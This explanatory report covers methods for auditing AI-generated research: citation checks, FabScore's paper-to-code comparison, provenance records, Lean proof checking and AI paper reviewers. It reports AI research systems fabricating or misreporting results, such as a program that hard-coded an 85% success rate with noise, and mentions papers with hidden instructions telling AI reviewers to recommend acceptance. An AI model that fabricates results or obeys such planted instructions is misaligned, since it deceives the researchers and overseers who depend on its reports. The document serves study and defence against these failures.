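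A fake case has also appeared in a legal database. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, the court sanctioned a lawyer over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how Judge Castel attached one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as a warning. He marked it "DO NOT CITE OR QUOTE AS LEGAL AUTHORITY", but the legal database Lexis displayed the fake case along with the ruling. A checker who only looked for the text on Lexis would have accepted the case as real.

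Courts have seen many invented citations since then. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, refers to sanctions in more than 2,000 court cases as of October. The newsletter mentions this figure only in passing, so it is a rough guide. It also doesn't show how common invented citations are, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Courts probably catch a larger share than journals do, since opposing lawyers have a good reason to look up every case.

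### Are invented references disappearing?

In late November 2026, Retraction Watch headlined its weekly round-up "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". In a test of 26 language models two months earlier, most of the references the models supplied were fabricated. The two results cover different models and tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to.

The headline probably refers to *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which repeated the tests behind 50 well-known findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of these findings came from 2023, when researchers asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works cited by its GPT-3.5 version were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation. In a blog post of the same title about the study,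 Turner (2026) describes the rate of invented citations in the best current models as at or near zero.

Queen and Zou classify the 2023 finding as "expired", meaning the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the problem can persist under that label, and some of the models they tested still invent citations.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models without web search could supply a reference removed from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers. The models were released between March 2023 and May 2026. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. Even for the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Rates for individual models ranged from 98.4% for the small model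 Ministral 3B to 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. But Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the papers it did name could not be found.

Topaz and colleagues asked for a source for a specific passage each time, which is harder than writing a literature review, where a model can choose famous works it remembers well. In 50 of the 69 passages, the original reference was itself fabricated, so a suitable real paper may not always have existed. Their results are a good guide to what a model without search does when asked to fill a gap in a text, but a weaker guide to the newest models or models that can look things up.

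Language models still make mistakes in references when they can search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, took 931 real papers, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each paper's title and leading authors, and asked for the full reference. With search switched on, the models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the references were fully correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. When a program fetched the official record and the model used it to revise its first answer, the share of fully correct references rose to 78.3%.

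A real paper cited with wrong details is harder to classify than an invented paper. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, when a model cited a real paper with a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly only 51.7% of the time. The incorrect lists typically had the right first author and invented co-authors. Zhao and colleagues would count such a reference as real because its title exists, while the AtomGPT tool might rate it "partial". An audit report should therefore state which errors it counts, or two careful auditors could give very different figures for the same document.

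Auditors will need to keep checking for invented references for some time, even if the best models have stopped producing them. Many people use smaller or older models, and a customer often doesn't know which model produced a report. Papers also take months to appear, so a reference list published today may come from last year's software. In Topaz's earlier audit of published papers, the rate of invented references was still rising in early 2026.

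### Real sources that don't support the claim

A cited source can exist and still not support the claim it is cited for. Suppose a report claims that a drug halves the risk of death and cites a real trial that measured only blood pressure. The title, authors and DOI all match, so looking up the reference won't reveal the problem. Somebody has to open the paper and compare the relevant passage with the claim.

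Zhao and colleagues believe that real references that fail to support the text are more common than invented ones, but they did not measure this. Topaz and colleagues didn't either, and they point out that judging a citation takes an expert because several papers may support the same claim. There still seems to be no reliable estimate of how often AI-written work contains this kind of error. Any estimate would need to be compared with the rate in human-written work, since citation errors were common in medical journals long before language models.

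Tay describes a typical design for academic search tools. The software retrieves real papers and labels each one, and the model cites them by putting these labels in its answer. Ordinary code then rejects any label that doesn't belong to a retrieved paper. This almost eliminates invented references, but the model can still exaggerate what a paper found, or take a point from one paper and cite another.

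Better models may make careless work harder to notice. At present, an invented reference is a useful sign that nobody checked the text. Bienz and colleagues tried and failed to make ChatGPT 5 produce a completely fabricated citation, and they expect such citations to disappear. They see them as a symptom of a larger problem, that researchers publish AI-generated text without verifying it. Researchers could soon produce an error-free reference list without opening any of the sources.

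Support is easier to check when each important claim has an exact quotation from the source beside it, which Hetzscholdt recommends for AI answers. A program can then search the source for the quotation, and a person only has to decide whether the passage supports the claim. The search would not have found the words that Deloitte invented and attributed to the judge. A quotation can still mislead when it is out of context, so the person should read the text around it. When a claim rests on the AI system's own calculations, there is no outside source to quote, so the checker needs a link to the code or log behind them.

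## Re-running AI-generated research and checking proofs by machine

Much AI-generated research takes place entirely on a computer, so an auditor who has the code can run it again. In mathematics and some software, an auditor can go further and have a program check a formal proof line by line. These methods test the work itself rather than relying on traces in the text, but they require files that a reader of the finished paper often doesn't have.

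### Comparing a paper with its code

In *FABSCORE* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe a tool that checks AI-written papers against the code behind them. A coding agent, which is a language model that can open files and run programs, does the work in four stages:

1. It lists every numerical result in the paper's tables and results section, along with every figure, and treats each as a separate claim.
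2. It compares each claim with the code, the data and any saved logs. This is sometimes enough, for example when the paper names one dataset and the code loads another.
3. Where reading doesn't settle the matter, it runs the experiment.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The code or its output supports the claim |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those in the paper |
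| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure |
| Result fabrication | Data and procedure match, but the numbers differ |
| No code files | Nothing in the files relates to the claim |
| Insufficient evidence | Some files relate to the claim, but not enough to decide |

If a claim has several faults, the agent records the earliest one, with data before procedure and procedure before results.

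"Fabrication" here means any mismatch between the paper and the code or its output, including honest programming mistakes such as an incorrectly coded formula.

One example comes from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author. Submission 220 reported that its method, BiCA, had a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5 points. The paper defined this as the share of attempts that reached the goal within a limited number of steps. Measuring it would require running the method many times and counting the successes. The submission's program instead took a success rate of 0.85 written into its code and added random noise. It would have printed a figure near 85% regardless of how well the method worked, and the noise gave the result a realistic margin of error.

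An auditor who only re-ran this program would have got about 85% again and might have concluded that the result was sound. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to compare the program with the paper's definition of success. In one of the simpler cases, a paper by an automated system called FARS reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its own results file recorded 2.2.

### What FabScore found

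Chen and colleagues applied the tool to 144 papers that came with code. Three fully automated research systems produced 90 of them, and the other 54 were Agents4Science submissions, which people had also worked on.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Not checkable | Fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
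| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| All | 144 | 6,978 | 50.0% | 28.8% | 21.2% | 47.9% |

About 40% of the 1,479 fabricated claims seem to be plain invention, based on mock data instead of real data, or on typed-in or simulated values instead of experimental results. Roughly another fifth came from wrong formulas. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the claims.

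The rates differ so much between sources that the overall 21.2% is a poor estimate for any particular AI system. FARS, the newest, did far better than the rest, and Chen and colleagues think stronger models and a more elaborate design may be the reason. AI Scientist had the benefit of fixed datasets and ready-made code to edit.

The accepted conference papers have a fairly low fabrication rate, 11.7%, but the agent could not check most of their claims. About 37% of the claims it could check were fabricated. A paper without code can therefore get a lower fabrication rate than an equally bad paper with code. Anyone who publishes such a rate should also report the share of claims that could not be checked, and a conference could reasonably treat a result without code as unsupported.

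To test the tool's precision, six AI researchers reviewed its flags on 30 of the papers. Two of them judged each flag independently and then agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of 144 flags (98.6%) when the tool used Anthropic's Claude Code as its checking agent, and 270 of 337 (80.1%) when it used OpenAI's Codex. Most of Codex's false alarms were claims for which there was too little evidence to judge. The reviewers could see the tool's explanation beside each flag, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

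Chen and colleagues did not measure recall, because that would have required finding every fabrication by hand, but their comparison gives a rough upper limit. Codex found 270 confirmed fabrications in the same 30 papers where Claude Code found 142, so Claude Code caught at most about 53% of the total, provided the two agents split the papers into claims in a similar way. The 21.2% figure came from Claude Code, so the true rate is probably higher. Even so, the tool found much that AI reviewers had missed. Those reviewers read the conference papers without running the code, and raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabricated claims.

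### When the answer key is wrong

Re-running code repeats any mistake in it. If a paper and its code both use the wrong formula, FabScore's verdict is "verified". A stronger check is for someone else to solve the same problem separately and compare the answers.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, collected from experts who had already solved them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The team asked for numerical answers that nobody could guess, so that a program could mark them. One problem required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four, and two of the weaker AI agents kept using the five-dimensional formulas. An auditor who re-ran their programs would get the same wrong answer every time, but a comparison with the expert's answer exposed the error.

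The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems. The team had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but consulting the experts revealed subtle errors in the reference solutions. Once these were fixed, Astra's answers to those problems all turned out to be right. Two other problems did not fully specify their conventions, so the team had to accept more than one answer.

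When an AI system's answer disagrees with the answer key, at least one of them is wrong, and as AI systems improve, the error is more often in the key. Suppose an AI system gets 2% of problems wrong and the experts who wrote the key get 4% wrong, independently. An auditor who assumes the key is right would then be mistaken in about two-thirds of the disagreements.

Checking only the disagreements misses cases where the AI system and the expert made the same mistake. That is unlikely with numbers this hard to guess, but it can happen if both relied on the same faulty formula in the literature. Auditors should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers that agree.

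### Storing the evidence for each claim

FabScore has to work out afterwards which file each number came from. A provenance record makes this unnecessary by storing the chain that links a claim to the log, data file, code or source it came from. An ordinary activity log is not enough because, as Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, it shows which papers an agent retrieved and what code it ran, but not which evidence supports which sentence.

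Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, propose a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, which sets out what a record needs for four kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | What the record must link it to |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | An earlier study showed X | A real work whose content fits the description |
| Number | The method scored 87.3% | The log or measurement that contains the number |
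| Method | The model has three layers | The code that builds it |
| Conclusion | The method beats the old one by 5% | The numbers and methods from which this follows |

The Google team also built ScientistOne, an AI research system that creates these links as it writes. In its draft, every sentence with a number has a hidden tag that points to a line in the experiment log, and a program checks that the number is there.

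*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed record. Suppose an AI-written draft claims a 4.2-percentage-point gain in accuracy, but the log shows a smaller one. The record would store the draft, the log, the claim, the log row it relies on, and the result of comparing the two values. An auditor could then retrieve all unsupported claims without reading thousands of log entries. Yin and colleagues also want systems to keep rejected versions and failed runs, because otherwise negative results disappear.

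### What two audits of AI research systems found

Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five systems, on problems such as how to route data cheaply between cloud servers. They re-ran each final program to see whether it reproduced the score in the paper, and looked up the references. They used language models to judge whether the code broke the rules of the task and whether it matched the method in the paper. They left one of the five problems out of the score check because its score depended on hardware speed.

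| System | Score reproduced | Broke the task's rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

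The score checks failed for very different reasons. In four papers, AI Scientist-v2 reported the score from one run but submitted the code from another. One of these papers reported 25.39, but the submitted code scored 22.79. Both numbers were in the system's records, so an auditor who only checked that 25.39 appeared in the logs would have passed the paper. The records have to link the reported score to the run that the paper describes.

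Several of AutoResearchClaw's failures came from the audit's own setup. Some programs crashed because the auditors ran them without their helper files, and others ran against a slightly different version of the scoring program. A score that doesn't reproduce is therefore a reason to look for the cause, which is only sometimes fabrication. Meng and colleagues also attribute most of AI Scientist-v2's rule-breaking to a poor fit between the system and these tasks.

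ScientistOne's results are impressive, but its developers also wrote the standard and ran the audit. In a separate test of its links, 627 of 639 numbers (98.1%) matched the log lines they were tagged with. Most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the checking program, such as treating the "80GB" in a hardware description as a result. But the program accepted differences of up to 5%, so a paper could report 104 where the log has 100, which is enough to turn a tie into a win.

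The system's own checks also missed an invented method in one of the 15 papers. The paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but its code was an ordinary routing method that never called a language model.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, built a similar system, XCIENTIST. They focus on how claims change between the first idea and the final paper, and check three links:

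- Does the earlier research support the idea that cites it?
- Is the design that ran the same as the one in the paper?
- Do the experiments support the conclusion?

In one project, XCIENTIST was asked to improve a traffic forecasting model by adding a correction to its predictions, but its first attempt replaced the model instead. The score from that attempt was real, but it measured a different design from the one proposed. Wang and colleagues call it "claim drift" when the system presents a claim as supported despite such a mismatch.

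They audited XCIENTIST and three other systems on three research topics. Their headline measure adds together the links that fail and the links that nobody can check for lack of evidence:

claim drift rate = (drifted + unverifiable) / all links checked

For XCIENTIST's use of earlier research in one project, this gives (1 + 4) / 43, or 11.6%. The measure's name is misleading, since four of those five cases only lacked evidence. The separate counts, totaled across all three topics, are more informative. After the first pass, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on the unverifiable links.

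| | XCIENTIST | Three other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Links checked | 362 | 344 |
| Drifted, first pass | 3 (0.8%) | 14 (4.1%) |
| Unverifiable, first pass | 26 (7.2%) | 172 (50.0%) |
| – then supported | 22 | 113 |
| – then drifted | 1 | 34 |
| – still unverifiable | 3 | 25 |

For the other three systems, about two-thirds of the unverifiable links were fine, while one in five had a real mismatch. A missing record is therefore weak evidence against a claim, but a good guide to which claims to check. When people reviewed 20 selected verdicts, they kept 14 and changed the other six to "supported", mostly because they found records that the automated audit had not examined.

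Wang and colleagues ran this audit on their own system, and each system made different claims, so the gap between the systems is less certain than it looks from the figures. The results support the claim that good records make checking easier more strongly than the claim that good records make the research more accurate.

### A record can be false too

Yin and colleagues write that a claim's entry in their record is "not a guarantee of truth". For example, the program in submission 220 could have had a perfect record. Its log would contain a success rate near 85%, and the tag in the paper would point to the right line, but the number would still be meaningless.

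A language model can write a fake log as easily as a fake paper. One defence is to have the software that runs the experiment write the log where the model can read it but not change it. Yin and colleagues would also store a hash of each file, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents that changes if anyone edits the file. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the hash was recorded, but not that its contents were true. A producer who controls the whole record could replace both the files and their hashes, unless an outsider keeps a copy of the originals.

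Rasheed and colleagues propose separately measuring how many claims link to evidence and how many of those links hold up. The first is easy to count, but an invented record could score perfectly on it. To measure the second, an auditor has to open some of the evidence and re-run some of the experiments, preferably without telling the producer in advance which ones.

### What a proof checker verifies

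Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a form that a computer can check step by step. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

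Proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the mathematician Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, show how much reading machine checking can save. The conjecture concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both involve multiplying numbers from different rows and columns. The determinant adds some of the products and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. For a table of the numbers 1 to 9, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450 (Gil, 2026, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*). The determinant of a large table can be calculated quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size, such as its square or cube. Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot be calculated this quickly using only addition and multiplication.

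*OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (miho, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. Anthropic's came from an internal version of its model Claude. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes that proof as a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files, and reports that Anthropic posted it before any mathematician had checked it. Lean can check all of those lines, so a human auditor mainly has to read the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it.

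That reading matters because Lean cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone had carelessly defined "quick" as at most *n* steps for a table with *n* rows and *n* columns. The permanent depends on all *n*² numbers in the table, and combining them takes at least *n*² − 1 steps. The theorem would be almost trivial to prove, but its last line would still read "VP ≠ VNP" and Lean would accept the proof.

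Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that AI-generated Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it. A careful auditor would do the following:

1. Read the statement and its definitions, or compare them with a version that experts have already agreed on.
2. Make sure that the proof is complete. Lean lets an author put a placeholder in an unfinished step and carry on.
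3. List the axioms, the assumptions that the proof takes for granted. An extra axiom could assume the very thing in question.
4. Check the proof against a separate copy of the statement, in case the AI system changed the original. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, recommends keeping the theorem statements in their own folder and using two comparison tools, SafeVerify and Comparator.
5. Run the proof through a second, independently written kernel, in case the first has a bug.

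Anthropic took these precautions with Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. The first step was easier than for VP ≠ VNP because Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, already contained an agreed statement of the theorem.

The second kernel is a sensible precaution. In August 2026, Lean's developers published an account of a bug that had left its kernel able to accept a false statement. Such bugs are rare, and a false proof would have to exploit one. Kleppmann considers it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker, but an AI system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept is more likely to find such a bug than a mathematician trying to prove a theorem.

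Auditors also need to ask how much of a paper the Lean code covers. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. According to Xena, about 45% came with some Lean code, and in many cases nobody had yet tested that code systematically. A sign error led OpenAI to retract three of the papers that had no Lean code, and a proof checker would catch that kind of mistake.

Anyone with the files can repeat a computer check of a proof, so a third party needs no help from the company that produced it, though explaining to people why the theorem is true is a separate task. *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician's Riemann hypothesis proof* (News Made Clear, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities declared their full confidence in an AI-assisted proof by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, after running computer checks on it.

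### Proofs about software

A checker can also verify a proof that a program does what its specification requires. Writing such a proof has taken so much work that few developers have tried it. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

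Kleppmann expects language models to make such proofs much cheaper, so that developers can verify far more software. But a proof covers only the properties in its specification. For example, a proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. The program could still crash on a larger input or calculate the wrong answers.

A customer who hears that software is "verified" should therefore ask what the proof covers. A specification can leave out something obvious. For example, if it requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that deletes the whole list meets it. Kleppmann writes that he would rather have AI-generated code with a proof than handwritten code. That is reasonable if somebody has checked the specification as carefully as people used to read the code.

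### Work that these methods cannot reach

Nobody can re-run a chemical reaction on a computer. Yin and colleagues would link laboratory claims to sample numbers, instrument files and approvals from the people in charge. These records would help an auditor just as patients' data helped Carlisle find problems in clinical trials. But they can't prove that the right substance was in the tube, so somebody has to repeat the experiment if the result is important. An automated laboratory can also misinterpret its measurements. Yin and colleagues mention an automated system for making new materials, where claims about the materials' novelty and yield later needed correction or led to disputes.

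AI-generated research can draw wrong conclusions from correct numbers. Rasheed and colleagues describe a project in which AI Scientist set out to reduce the resources needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Its new method raised accuracy but used more resources, and the paper presented this as an improvement in training efficiency. An auditor could trace each number to a log and still miss the error. Meng and colleagues leave qualitative observations out of their standard because judging them takes expertise, and their checker let through exaggerations such as "near-optimal". Much of a typical consulting report consists of qualitative statements like these.

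An auditor can check a forecast's data and arithmetic straight away, but has to wait to learn whether the forecast was right. Even then, one outcome proves little, because a forecast that gave an event a 70% chance may still have been good if the event doesn't happen. The auditor needs a large set of forecasts to check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and somebody has to store the exact wording and date of each forecast before the outcomes are known.

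## Using AI models as checkers

Re-running an experiment requires its code, which most papers and reports don't include. A language model can work from the text alone, and in a few minutes it can list whatever looks wrong in a paper, from an arithmetic error to a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results. GRIM and statcheck test only a few kinds of number, while a language model can comment on anything in the paper, though it also makes mistakes.

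### Projects that scan published papers

In late 2024, news outlets warned that black plastic kitchen utensils contained worrying amounts of flame retardants linked to cancer. An arithmetic mistake in the study behind the warnings had made exposure to a key chemical look ten times higher, relative to the safe limit, than it was. Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) reports that researchers showed an AI model could have found the mistake in seconds, which inspired two projects.

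The software engineer Steve Newman founded the Black Spatula Project to learn how many such errors language models can find, and how serious they are. Volunteers run models on papers, compare prompts and record the results, which subject experts check. The project's website suggests practising on WithdrarXiv, a collection of papers withdrawn from arXiv. By March 2025 the group had analysed about 500 papers. Joaquin Gulloso, who helps coordinate it, said it had found a "huge list" of errors, but the group was contacting the authors privately and had not published the list.

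The other project, YesNoError, works on a larger scale. Its founder, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, funds it with a cryptocurrency created for the purpose. The tool analysed more than 37,000 papers in two months, and its website named papers with suspected flaws, many of which no person had checked.

Gulloso told Nature that about 10% of the errors reported by the Black Spatula system were false alarms. This is the project's own estimate, not a published count of confirmed flags. In *ai checks papers for errors*, the blogger lennxa considers false alarms a small problem, since such a tool only has to do more good than harm. But Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers* reports that some researchers worried about false positives and damage to reputations. Their concern applies more to YesNoError. If it had flagged one error in each of its 37,000 papers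 and been wrong 10% of the time, its website would have listed false errors for about 3,700 papers.

### How many errors the models find

To measure recall, a tester needs papers with known errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and precision was at most 6.1%. True precision is probably higher, because a flag could be correct without matching a known error.

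Results on part of SPOT were much better a year later. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on SPOT's 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science. A single request to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which runs the same model many times, found 89.7%. PAT divides a paper into segments, uses more computing on the difficult ones and merges the reports. In one paper, the single request failed to catch a false claim that PAT disproved with a counterexample.

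The rise from 21.1% to 89.7% exaggerates the progress. Jayaram and colleagues left out the image errors that dominate SPOT, and they graded more leniently than the original test, giving credit for any logically equivalent description of an error. PAT can also search Google, where some of the retraction notices may be visible.

Other testers plant errors in sound papers and count how many a system finds. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used papers from its authors' own field. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight subjects, from econometrics to genomics. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used psychology papers, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used papers from astrophysics and machine learning.

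| Test | Papers | Best single system | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 5 in AI | Checker built on GPT-5 | 60.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight subjects | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | Skepthical | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81.1% |

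The best systems in the 2026 tests found seven or eight of every ten planted errors. Developers have released stronger models since, so current systems probably find more. But the detection rate also depends on how hard the tester makes the errors to find. Models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so he had to make it harder, partly by deleting information from the papers instead of adding mistakes.

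The systems were weak at detecting deletions. Seven of Litvak's 100 errors escaped all 11 systems, and all seven were omissions. For one of these, he had removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the plan before the study) and about having reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked, and a careful reviewer would ask about that.

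The instructions matter almost as much as the model. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, a one-sentence request for a referee report on each astrophysics paper, and it found 28.8% of the planted errors. With detailed instructions and the same tools, it found 61.0% and began writing scripts to check the numbers, but it still never fetched a cited paper. Skepthical, the team's own reviewer, must fetch the cited papers. It found 46.7% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models already knew that literature better.

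So "an AI checked this" means little by itself. In the same test, two small models trained to review papers found less than 3% of the errors. An audit report should name the model, give its instructions and list the steps it was forced to carry out.

### How many of the flags are right

Recall is easy to raise if nobody counts the false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of including a critical error. Ten runs would find about one critical error, but somebody would have to read around 100 comments to identify it. In Litvak's test, the top-scoring version of GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Nobody checked how many of the other comments were correct.

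Bianchi and colleagues measured their checker's precision as part of an audit of 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the AI journal TMLR. One pass of GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated figures, and a second pass was meant to remove false alarms. In one paper, the checker found a dataset's size given as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million.

The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. The team examined 316 flags by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. With the 60.0% recall from the planted errors, this gives a rough estimate of the true number:

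mistakes per paper ≈ 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

The estimate is uncertain because the hand-checked flags came only from papers with at least one apparently serious mistake, and the planted errors came from just five papers. The average number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices could explain part of the rise, but the number also rose when the team checked only the first ten pages.

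Most of the mistakes were minor. The checker found at least one possible mistake in 99.2% of the papers, so a flag alone is almost no help in deciding whether to trust a paper. The checker's severity ratings are more useful but less reliable. Of the confirmed mistakes, the checker rated 76 as potentially serious and the human reviewers rated 86, but they agreed on only 62.

Weaker models can do more harm than good as checkers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three openly available models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B flagged almost every article. The answers depended much more on the model than on the journal.

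People who review papers make false criticisms too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the original peer reviewers and some from three AI models. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which probably helped them keep to important ones.

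Zubeldia and colleagues report fewer false alarms. On unaltered astrophysics papers, only 2.8% of Skepthical's flags were clearly false. An automated panel judged the flags, and the figure leaves out doubtful cases. Criticisms of mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the stronger systems.

A reasonable guess, then, is that about one in six of a good checker's flags is wrong. Authors report slightly worse accuracy in practice. Google let authors run PAT on their submissions before two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, and it reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In a survey, about 56% of STOC respondents and 65% of ICML respondents said its comments were mostly or entirely factual, but more than 90% at each conference found it helpful. Only 857 authors answered, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond.

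### Why reading the text misses fabrication

A model given only a paper's text can check whether the paper is consistent with itself and with information from the model's training. A carefully fabricated result can pass both checks. That is how most of the fabricated claims in the FabScore study got past AI reviewers that did not run the code.

Audits are much more accurate with access to records of how the research was done. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a test on AI-generated research in which audits of the manuscript alone were 53.7% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing, since the test set was balanced. With the AI system's records, accuracy rose to 81.5%. The same paper cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated submissions designed to fool them. Some papers also contain hidden instructions to AI reviewers, for example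 to recommend acceptance.

An AI checker can try to reproduce results as well as read them if an auditor gives it tools and files. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions an agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics. It raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. The concerns were not confirmed errors, but a reader could not have found many of them from the text alone.

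### When producer and checker make the same mistakes

Suppose an AI system writes a report and two AI checkers review it, each of which misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If they always miss the same errors, both miss 10% and the second checker adds nothing. For anything in between, with *m* as the share each one misses and *ρ* as the correlation between their misses:

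missed by both = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) discusses plans to have AI agents research how to make later AI systems safe. It argues that these agents' errors will tend to coincide because the agents share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and training methods. For instance, agents trained against the same scoring system inherit its biases. For the same reasons, a checker built on the same model as the producer will tend to share the producer's errors. If both learned the same wrong formula, the checker will approve it. The two agents that made the same mistake in the TheoPhysEval physics test would probably have approved each other's answers.

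Bowkis and colleagues argue that human checkers may struggle too, because developers train models to produce work that people approve of, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they overlook. They do not measure this effect. Their argument is strongest for work that even experts find hard to judge, and weaker for calculations that anyone can repeat.

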